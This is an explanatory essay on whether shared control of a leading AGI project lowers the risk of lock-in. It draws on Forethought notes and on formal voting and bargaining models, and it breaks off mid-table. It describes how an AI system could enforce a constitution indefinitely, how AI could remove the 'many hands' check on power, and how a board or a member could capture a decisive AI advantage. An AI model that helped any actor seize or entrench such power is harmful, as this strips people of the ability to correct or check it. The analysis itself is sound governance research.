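# Group control of a leading AI project and whether bargaining among its controllers reduces the risk of lock-in

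## What it means for a group to hold a decisive AI advantage

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and several of them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do, and do it more cheaply. If one project got there well ahead of the rest, whoever controlled it might gain power that no government or rival could check. People usually worry that one person, a chief executive or a head of state, would use the systems to rule alone. The usual remedy is group control, in which no single person can direct the project without the consent of some others. Group control clearly makes it harder for one person to dictate the future at first. Its later effects are less clear, because the members can strike a bargain that none of them can later undo, and one member can push the others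 aside.

A decisive AI advantage is a lead in AI large enough that its holder could override every other actor if it chose to. The idea comes from an older term, "decisive strategic advantage". In *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar use that term to mean a technological and general lead big enough for complete world domination. In a scenario they call speculative, a project automates more than 99% of the economy, raises an army very quickly, disarms other powers without bloodshed and stops anyone else from catching up. The definition concerns what the holder could do. A project in that position might still choose to publish its models or give their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to political leaders.

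### Lock-in

Lock-in is, roughly, an event after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it more precisely. A feature becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome before that time and significantly less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities that still have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is all powerful actors coming to hold values from a narrow range, with little chance that any of them will ever adopt values outside it.

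The definition of lock-in depends on what an extremely well-informed observer would predict. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord had instead described key aspects of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change, which raises the question of who would be unable to change them. Ord's wording does not fit well when a ruler could restore elections tomorrow but never will.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks the 2022 definition is the best available but finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that society cannot escape, but in some of the central cases people could change course and won't. Defining lock-in as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society can settle into a cycle of booms and busts, or keep changing along a path that one early event largely determined. His example is whether the United States or China becomes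 the dominant power after someone builds aligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability that does what its makers intend). Either country's government might change a great deal over the centuries, but which country became dominant would still matter in the long run. It is also unclear how much uncertainty has to disappear before the reduction counts as significant. He prefers to talk about "persistent path-dependence", of which lock-in is an extreme form.

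Finnveden and colleagues also admit that their definition groups a rash decision to impose one person's current opinions with a thoughtful society that remains willing to change its mind but probably won't. This weakness matters when a group holds the advantage, because a long, fair negotiation and a hurried deal to divide control could both count as lock-in.

They also point out that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. A board in charge of obedient AI would be such an institution. Revolt, invasion and old age might no longer threaten it, leaving the board's own procedures as the only way to change it.

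### How AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely

MacAskill describes four steps by which a dominant power (a country, a company, an allied coalition or a world government) could make a constitution last:

1. It aligns an AGI with the text, so that the system understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce. Either the AGI runs the state directly, or all military and police AI obeys the constitution, refers unclear cases to the AGI and stops anyone from building forces with other loyalties.
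3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check whether the working systems, which learn and change on the job, still hold to their first goals.

The last step has no human equivalent. MacAskill compares it to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the Constitution, whereas the United States has to rely on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

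Storage is the part engineers understand best. Suppose each copy of a stored value goes wrong independently with probability 1 in 100, and the system follows the majority. With three copies the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that running a computation of *w* operations reliably takes about *w* log *w* operations, which is manageable even when *w* is huge. It is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but a meteor strike could destroy several nearby copies at once, so the copies have to be far apart.

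These measures don't help if an AI's values change because of something it has learned. For that problem, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting several fresh copies of the original AI, giving each the evidence in a different order, and having them debate it. If the conclusion depends on the order, something has gone wrong. Systems with less information about a task could also supervise those with more. An institution worried enough about drift could forbid any line of thought that causes trouble, and in the extreme case stop philosophy and technology altogether.

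They do not claim to have ruled out every source of drift, and the scheme depends on solving alignment. They think a comparatively easy version of alignment would be enough, because the scheme needs only human-level systems and a dominant institution could ban less reliable competitors. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which would be possible even under complete stagnation.

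Earlier regimes had to rely on people rather than AI. Leaders died, heirs disagreed, and soldiers sometimes refused to fire. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes the need for "many hands" as a natural check on illegitimate power. It warns that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

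A group can reach lock-in without intending it at the outset. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes a government that can secure itself for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. If the periods keep doubling, the first ten add up to more than ten thousand years. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Members who would never vote for a permanent settlement could still arrive at one through a series of extensions that each look reasonable. Rivals could use the same technology for a treaty, since an AI built to enforce their deal might make their promises binding.

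### Why the board would have the last word

An AI system's alignment target is the written specification of the values and instructions it is built to follow. AI developers currently write these targets. Anthropic treats its constitution for Claude as the final authority on its vision for the models, and expects to keep revising it. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, contains a chain of command. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI first, then the developers who build on its models, then users. When instructions conflict, the model is supposed to prioritize them by level of authority, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

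Claude's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate grab for power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is a real constraint on paper, but Anthropic can amend the document, which covers its general-access models and does not fully fit some specialised ones. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes a modest promise that Anthropic will always consult Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's authors, and the newest Claude Opus model before any change, without giving either a veto, and will say publicly when it overrides either of them.

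MacAskill and Hadshar extend this arrangement to a world with AGI. If alignment is achievable, the first project to build AGI must choose what to align it to. The most obvious choice, they think, is to give the project's governing board ultimate authority, including the authority to settle cases the text leaves unclear and to amend it. The project then controls its AGI and any systems the AGI builds. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the project also gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A board set up to run a research programme would then be an unelected de facto world government.

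A group can hold a decisive AI advantage only if three conditions are met. First, there must be a large intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI so fast that a small lead becomes an enormous one. The faster, longer and more self-contained this process is, the stronger the project becomes. Second, alignment must work, because otherwise nobody controls the AI. Third, no outsider must intervene while intervention is still possible. Forethought's note, a work in progress, claims only that nobody can rule out a very fast and very concentrated explosion.

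The weakest part of the argument is probably its assumption about the board. Formal authority over an AI system matters only if the system and the staff who train it treat the board's decision as final. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that a chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them, or begin to ignore them once AGI exists. They establish that the board has the final say by default, but leave open whether it would keep it.

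Outside checks on the leading AI companies in the United States were weak in the autumn of 2026. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. President Trump had picked four officials to run a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Company executives had also signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. But a government with an army can act without a statute if it is alarmed enough, so weak rules do not prove that no check would come.

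### Four holders, three outcomes

How likely an outside check is depends a good deal on who holds the project.

- A **company board** is the most exposed. Anthropic's directors, for instance, sit under a government that can monitor the company and seize it.
- A **single government**, as in a project run by Washington alone, has no such superior. Other countries would have to threaten war, or cut off the parts needed to make advanced chips.
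- An **alliance** is a set of states that keep their own forces and bind themselves by treaty. Two nuclear powers might agree, for example, that all military AI on both sides will enforce the terms between them.
- A **consortium with shares** gives its members votes in proportion to what they put in. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is the model that MacAskill favours for AGI.

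MacAskill and Hadshar observe that a multilateral project would have more hard power than one country, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside. They also favour such a project because its members can restrain one another. But as the group gets broader, outsiders can do less to check it, so more depends on whether its members actually restrain one another.

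The group's use of its position can have three outcomes. In an *open arrangement*, later deciders can still change the major choices without undue difficulty. Intelsat's members, for example, began negotiating definitive agreements in 1969 and brought them into force in 1973, and the organisation went private in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A *frozen compromise* is a negotiated deal that persists because those who could change it cannot agree to. The veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council is one example, since each member can block any amendment that would remove it. In *capture*, one member comes to decide alone, whatever the formal rules are. Stalin's Great Terror of 1936 to 1938 purged the Communist Party of opposition to him, though its committees continued to exist.

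Keeping the future open can require some lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, an AI that enforced only regular elections would lock in those elections while keeping most of the future open. Even capture by a dictator would not make the outcome permanent right away, because the dictator might later give up power. MacAskill doubts that many would, and expects a dictator who never has to hear an opposing argument to reflect less.

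### Deadlock and the default

Whether disagreement within a group prevents lock-in depends on the default, which is what stays or comes into force if the group agrees on nothing new. Suppose every member is a veto player, a member whose consent is required for any change from the default. A proposal then passes only if every member accepts it over the default. Otherwise the default stands, even if it is irreversible, unfair, or something that no one chose.

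The effect of deadlock depends on the default set by the founding agreement. If the agreement bars the project from giving any AI enforcement powers until all members consent, deadlock keeps that decision open, at least for as long as the project keeps its lead. If it puts an alignment target in force until all members consent to a new one, deadlock keeps the existing target in place. If the agreement lapses when talks fail, the member hosting the data centres may keep them and so take control of the project.

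What happens by default can also do damage while the members argue. Writing about space settlement for Forethought, MacAskill considers what happens if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack and go to whoever arrives first. If a group never agreed on how to divide them, early settlers would make that choice by claiming them.

An interim arrangement is a founding agreement that commits its members to negotiate a replacement by a set time. MacAskill drafts one in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), with definitive arrangements due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. The deadline is meant to keep the future open, but whether it does depends on what happens if the members miss it. If the interim terms simply continued, the United States would have little reason to hurry, because it gets 52% of the votes in his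 plan and could win any vote that needs a simple majority.

### A group against one person from the same pool

To test whether sharing control helps, a group should be compared with one person drawn at random from the same pool. For example, nine heads of government deciding together could be compared with one of the nine, picked by lot, deciding alone. A committee of elected leaders will look better than Stalin, but much of that difference comes from who they are rather than from sharing control. MacAskill notes that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

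MacAskill's plan has nine founding members. In the same Forethought note, he argues that if few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, the median leader is much less likely to want it than a randomly selected one. If, purely for illustration, each of the nine members' leaders independently has a 10% chance of wanting to be an autocrat, the chance that a majority of them want it is less than 0.1%, compared with 10% for a randomly selected leader. The chance that at least one of the nine wants it is about 61%.

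So the group of nine is far safer than the individual if its majority really does decide, but it is also far more likely to include someone who would like to take it over. If a member did take over, it would most likely be the one who most wanted to, rather than a random one of the nine.

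## Models of groups that could wait and learn

Economists who study voting have compared a single decision-maker with a group of people just like her. The groups choose between a familiar option and an uncertain one, and the members gradually learn whether the uncertain one suits them. In the best-known model, people who share control are less willing to try the uncertain option than any of them would be alone. Whether this reluctance protects the long-term future depends on which option lasts.

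Strulovici (2010), in *Learning While Voting*, imagines a group with an odd number of members who vote again and again, by simple majority, between two options. The safe option pays every member the same known amount, *s* per unit of time. The risky option suits some members and not others. Those it suits receive occasional payments that average *g* per unit of time, where *g* is larger than *s*, and the rest get nothing. (Freer, Martinelli and Wang later tested the model in a laboratory.)

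All members start with the same belief *p*, the probability that the risky option suits them, and whether it suits one member gives no information about whether it suits another. A member's first payment, which everyone can see, proves that the option suits her. Members still waiting for their first payment grow more pessimistic. If the group goes back to the safe option, nobody learns anything more, so nobody ever has a reason to reconsider.

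### What one person would do

Strulovici's 2009 draft of *Learning While Voting* starts with a group of one. If she cared only about the present, she would try the risky option whenever its average pay, *pg*, was at least *s*. That gives the myopic cut-off, *s/g*. But trying it also teaches her something, so she should be willing to accept lower pay for a while. Her actual cut-off is

*p* = *μs* / (*μg* + (*g* − *s*)).

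Here *μ* is *r*/*λ*, where *r* is her discount rate and *λ* is the rate at which payments arrive if the option suits her. A high *μ* means she is impatient relative to how fast she can learn.

The formula comes from comparing what she gives up and what she gains by trying for one more moment. She gives up *s* and gets *pg* on average. Her first payment arrives at a rate of *λp*, and it changes the value of her future from *s/r* (getting *s* for ever) to *g/r* (getting *g* for ever). At the cut-off, her expected gains equal what she gives up, so *pg* + *λp*(*g* − *s*)/*r* = *s*. Solving for *p* gives the formula.

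When *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and *r* = *λ* = *μ* = 1, the lone decider's cut-off is 1/3 and the myopic cut-off is 1/2. At a belief of 0.4, the risky option pays only 0.8 on average, but she tries it anyway. She has a one-in-ten chance of getting a payment before her belief falls to 1/3, in which case she keeps the risky option for ever. Otherwise, she gives it up for good when her belief reaches 1/3.

Strulovici proves that as a group grows, its cut-off approaches the myopic one. The cut-off for a very large group is therefore close to 1/2, so at 0.4 the group stays with the safe option. With thousands of voters, a member who learns something has almost no chance of getting to act on it. Solving his equations for just three members, with the same numbers, gives a starting cut-off of about 0.42, so three people at 0.4 would also refuse an experiment that any of them would have run alone.

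The gap between a lone decider and a very large group grows with patience. If *μ* is 0.1, the lone decider keeps trying until her belief falls to 1/12, while the group still stops when its belief is near 1/2. People who control a project whose decisions might stand for centuries ought to be patient, and patient people lose the most learning when they share control.

### The loser trap and winner frustration

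Two risks explain the difference. Strulovici's 2008 draft of *Learning While Voting* introduces them with an example in which three friends choose a restaurant every weekend by majority vote. A new restaurant opens, and each friend has an even chance of liking it and will know after one visit.

With probability 1/8, Ann and Bob like it and Chris doesn't, so Chris has to go back every weekend. This is the *loser trap*, in which a majority of winners makes the risky option permanent for members it doesn't suit. Also with probability 1/8, only Chris likes it, so the group never goes back. This is *winner frustration*, in which the majority returns to the safe option and a member who has found something better can't have it. In both cases Chris can't use what he has learned, and that possibility makes the visit worth less to him beforehand, as it does for Ann and Bob.

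Winner frustration explains most of the result for the group of three at a belief of 0.4. For a lone decider, the first payment raises the value of the future from 1 to 2. For the first winner in the group, it rises only to about 1.22, because the other two will go back to the safe option once their belief falls to about 0.37, unless one of them succeeds first.

The loser trap is easiest to see when learning is nearly instant. Suppose that two members of a group of five already know that the risky option suits them, and the other three each believe there is a 0.2 chance that it suits them. One more success gives the winners a majority. For each unsure member, there is a one in three chance that the next success is her own, which gains her 1. There is a two in three chance that it is another unsure member's, which leaves her permanently with an option worth 0.4 to her on average, when the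 safe one was worth 1. She loses on average, so the three vote to stop even though learning would take almost no time. The whole group can foresee this, so it never tries the risky option. A single decision-maker would always choose to learn if the answer were instant and required no sacrifice.

While the winners are still a minority, each new one makes the unsure members more willing to go on, because anyone who wins later will have that winner as an ally. This is why the cut-off for three members drops from 0.42 to 0.37 after the first success. The remaining members become worse off only when the winners reach a majority.

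### Why the required majority should rise

Changing the required majority reduces one risk but increases the other. If the risky option needs everyone's consent, nobody can fall into the loser trap, but a winner keeps the option only if everyone else turns out to be a winner too. If everyone must consent to return to the safe option, winner frustration disappears but the loser trap is at its worst. Strulovici shows that for any two fixed thresholds, each does better than the other in some circumstances, and that no fixed threshold reliably matches the choice of a planner who maximises the members' total payoff.

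With the same numbers as before, his equations give these cut-offs, below which each decider gives up:

| Who decides | Before any success | After one member succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.33 | never gives up |
| Three members, simple majority | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| A planner for the three | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| A very large group, simple majority | near 0.50 | near 0.50 |

The majority's biggest mistake comes after the first success, when two unsure members ignore how much the winner is gaining.

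A voting threshold that rises on a schedule can fix this. If the option is worth keeping, winners should accumulate, so the group should require more winners as time passes. Suppose the three members start at 0.4 and payments come about once a year to anyone the option suits. The trial would run for roughly the first three weeks whether or not anyone had succeeded. After that, continuing it would require one vote, and from about sixteen months on, it would require two.

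The members have to set the schedule at the outset and not change it afterward. Strulovici also considers a procedure in which each vote sets the length of the next trial and the majority needed at the end of it. This procedure can fail because whoever controls a vote uses it to ignore everyone else. An AI that enforced the original schedule could solve the problem, but it would also lock in that schedule.

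The direction of the schedule also depends on good news arriving in bursts. If the risky option instead brings steady benefits and then suddenly harms some members, the absence of harm is good news, and the members who haven't been hurt may continue with it for too long over the objections of those who have. The group can then take too much risk instead of being too cautious. Advanced AI may well be more like this case, since a system could work without apparent problems for years before it fails.

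### When a group would pay to avoid information

Information can have negative value when control is shared. *When Collective Ignorance is Bliss* (Ginzburg and Guerra, 2017) gives an example with three members, two equally likely states of the world and a reform that needs a majority. In the first state, Anna gains 3 from the reform and Bob loses 1. In the second, Anna loses 1 and Bob gains 3. Claire loses 3 in both.

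If the group votes without knowing whether Anna or Bob will lose from the reform, each of them expects to gain 1, and the reform passes. If the group finds out first, the loser joins Claire in voting against the reform, and it fails. Anna and Bob would therefore each give up as much as 1 to stop the group from finding out, and together they have enough votes to do so. Ginzburg and Guerra prove that, under simple majority rule, a majority blocks learning exactly when the two camps whose preferences depend on the facts are closer in size than the two camps whose preferences are fixed.

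Similarly, two governments might support an untested alignment target for AI because each expects it to favour its own side, and then vote down the test that would show which side it favours.

Strulovici finds a related effect when members can receive both good and bad news. A group of three may reject the risky option even though its average payoff is higher, because one member's failure encourages the others to continue and one member's success makes them want to stop. In his numerical example, this happens only when beliefs are between 0.9091 and 0.9095, so the example shows that the effect is possible but gives no reason to think it is common.

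Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026) raise a good objection to reading too much into these models. In *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, they argue that groups learn too little in Strulovici's model because he assumes that all members start out identical, so information can only make them disagree. In their example, a change is equally likely to make Jane lose 1 or gain 6. If she were deciding alone, learning which would be worth 0.5 to her. It would be worth 3 if two colleagues would reject the change without the information, but the information would always bring one of them over to her side. It would be worth nothing if they were going to adopt the change whatever the information showed.

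The members of a real AI project would start out divided, and the effect of sharing control would depend largely on what they disagree about. A test could settle a disagreement about whether a system will follow its instructions, and sharing control might make the members want more testing. But if they disagree about which values the system should serve, more information may only show them how far apart they are.

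### Bias toward the status quo

Strulovici's model builds on an older explanation of why voters reject reforms that would benefit most of them. In the main example in *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991), 40% of people work in an industry that a reform would help, and each would gain 0.2. Of the other 60%, a third would move into that industry and also gain 0.2, while the rest would lose 0.2. In total, 60% of people would end up better off. But the people outside the industry don't know which of them will be able to move, so each expects to lose about 0.067, and this majority votes against the reform.

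A majority can also make the opposite mistake and approve a reform that turns out to hurt most people. Voters can then see how the reform has affected them and repeal it, but they don't learn how a rejected reform would have affected them, so they go on rejecting it. This asymmetry produces the bias toward the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reform in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments pushed it through against the wishes of business, and business later became its firmest defender.

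Their argument holds only if the reform can be repealed. If AI enforced it from the first day, a mistaken adoption would last as long as a mistaken rejection, and the asymmetry would disappear. A published comment under the same title, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that even an ordinary reform can become hard to undo, because people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it. Some of them would have rejected it had they known how it would turn out.

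### The option to wait

A permanent commitment differs from Strulovici's risky option because the group can't reverse it and can keep learning while it waits. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies this case. In each of two periods, a project pays 1 to some members and nothing to others, and it costs every member *c*. Members know their own payoff for the first period, but their payoff for the second is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The group can start the project now, which binds it for both periods, or wait and vote again once members know their second payoff.

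A group can be worse off for having the option to wait, though a lone investor never can. Suppose that *c* is 0.78, the group is large and a simple majority decides. A member who gains today expects to lose 0.06 over the two periods if the project starts now (1 + 0.5 − 1.56). If the group waits, there is about an even chance that the next majority will approve the project, and by then she may be one of the losers, so her expected loss from waiting is 0.14. She therefore votes to start an irreversible project now, even though she expects to lose from it, because she fears what the others will do later. If the second vote required unanimity, she would prefer to wait because she could block the project then.

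If *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, simple majority is the best rule for a single final vote but the worst rule when the group can wait, behind even unanimity. The best threshold is then between 7/11 (about 64%) and 2/3. Messner and Polborn find that members of groups larger than five do better on average with one final vote than with the option to wait, even under the best fixed threshold. The option becomes valuable again if the second vote can require a larger majority than the first.

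Chan, Suen and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, reach a similar view of majority rule through a different argument. They find that it gives impatient members more influence than supermajority rules do, and that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions.

These results probably apply better to a board facing an unfamiliar technology than to governments with old quarrels, which already know a lot about what they will want in ten years. In Messner and Polborn's model, a member's second payoff is independent of her first. If the two were perfectly correlated, simple majority would again be best.

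### Which option is the safe one?

Suppose that the safe option is the present situation, in which no AI has permanent powers of enforcement, and the risky option is to give one those powers. Then the caution in Strulovici's model reduces the risk of lock-in, which supports sharing control, because a group would decline to grant powers that one of its members might have granted alone. But Strulovici's risky option is a trial that the group can stop until the winners have a majority, and he leaves irreversible decisions for later work. If the powers can't be tried out first, Messner and Polborn's model fits better, and in that model a simple majority may commit early because its members fear the next vote. On this reading, the argument for group control is therefore mainly an argument for requiring a supermajority.

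The safe option could equally be a rule already in force, such as the alignment target in a founding agreement, and the risky option could be trying a different one. The group's reluctance to experiment then protects the existing rule. The members never learn whether the alternative would have suited them, so they never change their votes, and they keep a compromise that one person would have been more likely to abandon. The status quo bias that Fernandez and Rodrik describe also supports this reading. The loser trap could instead make the new target permanent, because if the group tries it and a majority likes it, the majority can keep it for good. Sharing control would change which rule lasts, but it would not make that rule easier to revise.

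As with deadlock, the outcome depends on the founding default. The second reading seems more likely for a project that has already deployed powerful systems, since those systems must be following some target while the board talks.

These models mostly leave out capture because they assume the voting rule always holds. Strulovici comes closest to addressing it when he notes that winners may gain political power along with their payoffs. Their influence then grows just when the ideal schedule would raise the voting threshold they must meet, and members who foresee this will be even less willing to begin. In an AI project, the member that gains most from the systems may also be the one whose army they strengthen.

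The models also leave out everyone who has no vote. The planner adds up only the members' payoffs, and the lone decider counts only her own. If she starts with a 0.4 probability that the risky option suits her and finds that it does, she keeps it permanently, even though it suits only four in ten of the other people who live under it. Their average payoff is 0.8, compared with 1 under the safe option.

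## Models of bargaining when the last deal stays in force

In these learning models, group members gradually find out what suits them. People who control an AI project will often already know what they want and disagree about it, and each deal they make will stay in force until they replace it. This may produce a frozen compromise, in which members block changes they favour because they might not be able to reverse them later. It may instead produce capture, in which a member with a veto takes a little more at each renegotiation until the others have nothing left.

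### How far apart the members are

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis gives the simplest account of deadlock, which he and others have tested on legislation. Each member has a favorite policy on a line and always prefers whatever is closer to it. If three members' favorites are at 2, 5 and 9, and any change needs all three to agree, a default of 6 cannot change, because the member at 2 rejects every move up and the member at 9 rejects every move down. The same is true of any default from 2 to 9.

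A fourth member at 12 would widen the frozen range to 2–12, but one at 7 would not change it, because she would agree to any move that both outer members accept. The width of the range depends on the distance between the outermost members, so adding people between them does not widen it. Under simple majority rule, the original three could replace any default except 5.

Members can change a default that lies outside the range, but only once. If the default is 0, everyone wants something higher, and the member at 2 will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from her as 0 is. She would propose 2, while the member at 9 would propose 4. Either policy falls inside the range, so the first proposer's choice is permanent.

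Members who have been unable to agree on changing a deal should be able to do so if circumstances change enough. Suppose a crisis moves each member's favourite policy up by 5, to 7, 10 and 14. A default of 6 is now too low for all of them, so they should agree to raise it. But this assumes that members consider only the current vote.

### Voting against a change you want

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study members who also think about the next vote. In their main example, public spending, everyone may want to spend more during a recession, but fiscal conservatives hesitate because the others could veto a return to lower spending once the economy recovers. In a boom, the others hesitate to cut spending because the conservatives could veto a later increase.

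In the basic model, two members choose between policies L and R in every period, and the last policy stays unless both agree to change it. Their preferences vary with circumstances, but one always likes R more than the other does. Each votes for her preferred default unless the alternative is currently better by more than some margin. This margin depends on how much she expects the default to matter later, and the default matters only when the two disagree. So a member can favour R on average and still defend L if she is the less keen of the two on R, because whenever they disagree, she will be the one who wants L.

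The equations in Dziuda and Loeper's 2010 draft are easy to solve for a simple case. Each year brings a shock that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. For Ada, R is better than L by the shock plus 0.3. For Ben, it is better by the shock minus 0.3. They disagree when the shock is between −0.3 and 0.3, which is 30% of the time. Each gives next year 90% of the weight of this year.

At the last vote, Ada and Ben each vote for the option they prefer, and they disagree 30% of the time. In those cases, Ada gains 0.3 on average if the default is R rather than L. At the vote before, having R as the next default is therefore worth 0.09 to her, or 0.081 after discounting, so she won't agree to L unless it beats R by more than 0.081. Ben likewise won't agree to R unless it beats L by more than 0.081 for him, so they disagree 38% of the time. More frequent disagreement makes the default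 more valuable, which widens both margins again at the vote before that. With ten votes left they disagree 61% of the time, and with eighteen or more left they never agree. Ada then votes to keep R even if the shock is −1, which makes L better by 0.7 for her and by 1.3 for Ben.

In this example, two people who want the same thing 70% of the time end up with a policy that no longer responds to events. If the votes go on forever, complete gridlock is the only equilibrium (a pair of voting strategies that neither person would gain by changing alone). Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 draft proves more generally that if members' preferences are far enough apart, their votes approach complete gridlock as the members become very patient. In the example, very patient members reach complete gridlock when their wishes conflict just over a quarter of the time.

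The published paper finds that gridlock can occur however similar the members' preferences are, provided they are patient enough. If Ada and Ben's difference shrinks from 0.3 to 0.01, they want different things in only 1% of years. They can still reach gridlock if each gives next year 99.5% of the weight of this one and is convinced that the other will never again agree to a change. If Ada lets the policy move from R to L, she expects to be stuck with L and to lose an average of 0.01 a year for ever, which is equivalent to a loss of 1.99 today. The most she can gain from L this year is 0.99, so she refuses. Ben refuses to move from L to R for the same reason, so each one's belief about the other proves correct.

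This pair also has a much better equilibrium, in which both members expect cooperation and vote against each other only about 1% of the time. The 2011 draft proves that the equilibrium with the least biased voting is always the best one for both members, and the 2010 draft shows that a long but finite series of votes leads to it. So members this similar get stuck only if they expect to, while members with the larger difference get stuck whatever they expect.

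### Sunset clauses

The problem arises because each vote sets both today's policy and tomorrow's default. A sunset clause can separate the two. If the policy always expires before the next vote and reverts to the same fallback, members don't have to protect their future positions, so they vote for what they currently want. Ada and Ben would then disagree 30% of the time instead of always.

Some tax and spending laws already expire unless legislators renew them. Congress gave the 1968 Vietnam War tax surcharge a two-year limit and the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 a ten-year one, and Britain's Parliament must renew the income tax every year. About a third of the US federal budget falls to zero unless Congress renews it.

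Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 draft proves that if the fallback can vary with circumstances, some schedule of fallbacks always gives the members at least as high a total payoff as letting the last deal stand. If the fallback must be the same in all circumstances, letting the last deal stand can do better when conditions change slowly and members mostly agree, though the advantage is small in the draft's worked example.

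The fallback still favours somebody. If it is R, Ada gets R in every year that she and Ben disagree, and Ben might refuse to join on those terms. The members also have to be unable to drop the clause when it becomes inconvenient, which probably means entrenching it, and they have to be able to end the terms when they expire. A clause that withdraws an AI system's enforcement powers after five years has no effect if no one can switch the system off by then. MacAskill's interim arrangement would work as a sunset clause only if its terms ended at the deadline.

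Members can get some of the benefit of a sunset clause by choosing a policy nobody likes very much. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019), in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*, consider two legislators who must both agree to introduce a measure and to repeal it. The more reluctant one may refuse an efficient measure, because the keen one could later block its repeal, but accept a clumsy one that the keen one will give up sooner. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that this is why some Republicans preferred regulation of power plants to a carbon tax, which the conservative commentator Jim Manzi had called a "one-way door". Having the clumsy option can make both legislators better off, mainly when their preferences are moderately far apart and conditions are volatile. Similarly, the members of an AI project might agree to give a system powers that are slow, expensive and dependent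 on human sign-off, even if they would never agree to a version that worked smoothly.

### Lower majorities

Requiring fewer votes also reduces gridlock. With two options and simple majority rule, the same member casts the deciding vote each time. She can change the policy back whenever she likes, so she has no reason to defend a default. As the required majority rises, more people have to agree, and each becomes more stubborn. *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018) extends the analysis to lawmaking more generally and finds that this stubbornness grows with the volatility of the environment and with how far apart members expect to be in future. Both could be large for a group in charge of fast-moving technology.

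Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, also find that unanimity can lead to waste when members can announce in advance that they will reject anything below a certain share. A wasteful equilibrium then always exists under unanimity, but never under a rule that requires fewer votes.

This conflicts with what Messner and Polborn's model of waiting suggested, that a group should require a supermajority before committing itself irreversibly. The founding agreement can reconcile the two by setting a high threshold for permanent grants of power and a low one for decisions that a later vote can reverse. But it is difficult to tell which kind a given decision is, and members will have an interest in misclassifying it.

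Dziuda and Loeper find that when a voting rule makes change easier in one direction than the other, members partly undo the bias by voting differently. In the US Congress, for example, measures that raise the deficit can need 60% of the votes, while measures that reduce it need a simple majority. Legislators who like higher spending know that they will struggle to restore it after a cut, so they resist cuts harder, and deficits may fall less often than under a rule that treats both directions the same. If an AI system's powers were easier to withdraw than to grant, their supporters would have the same reason to resist a temporary suspension.

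More worryingly, the 2010 draft shows that gridlock can be so harmful that each of the two members would rather give up her veto and let the other decide alone. This is true of Ada and Ben. If they are stuck at L, Ben's favourite, his average payoff is 0 a year, since L is always worth 0 on this scale. If Ada alone chose, she would pick R whenever the shock was above −0.3, and Ben would average about 0.03. He does slightly better under her rule than under a permanent deadlock in his favour because she at least responds to large shocks, and Ada does better too.

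In the model, a dictator can only choose between L and R. Someone who took sole charge of a decisive AI advantage could do much more, including to Ben. But the members of a deadlocked project would still be tempted to hand control to someone who could act, so their compromise may not last.

### Capture by a veto player

Besides choosing between policies, members divide things such as computing power, revenue and votes. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models three members, one with a veto, who divide a fixed budget in every round. One member, picked at random with equal odds, proposes a division. It passes if the veto player and at least one other member vote for it. Otherwise the last division stands.

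Suppose that the members care only about the present round, and that each votes for any proposal that leaves her no worse off. The veto player starts with 1/5 and the other two, Ada and Ben, with 2/5 each. Two proposals by the veto player are enough for him to take everything:

| | Veto player | Ada | Ben | Whose vote he buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | |
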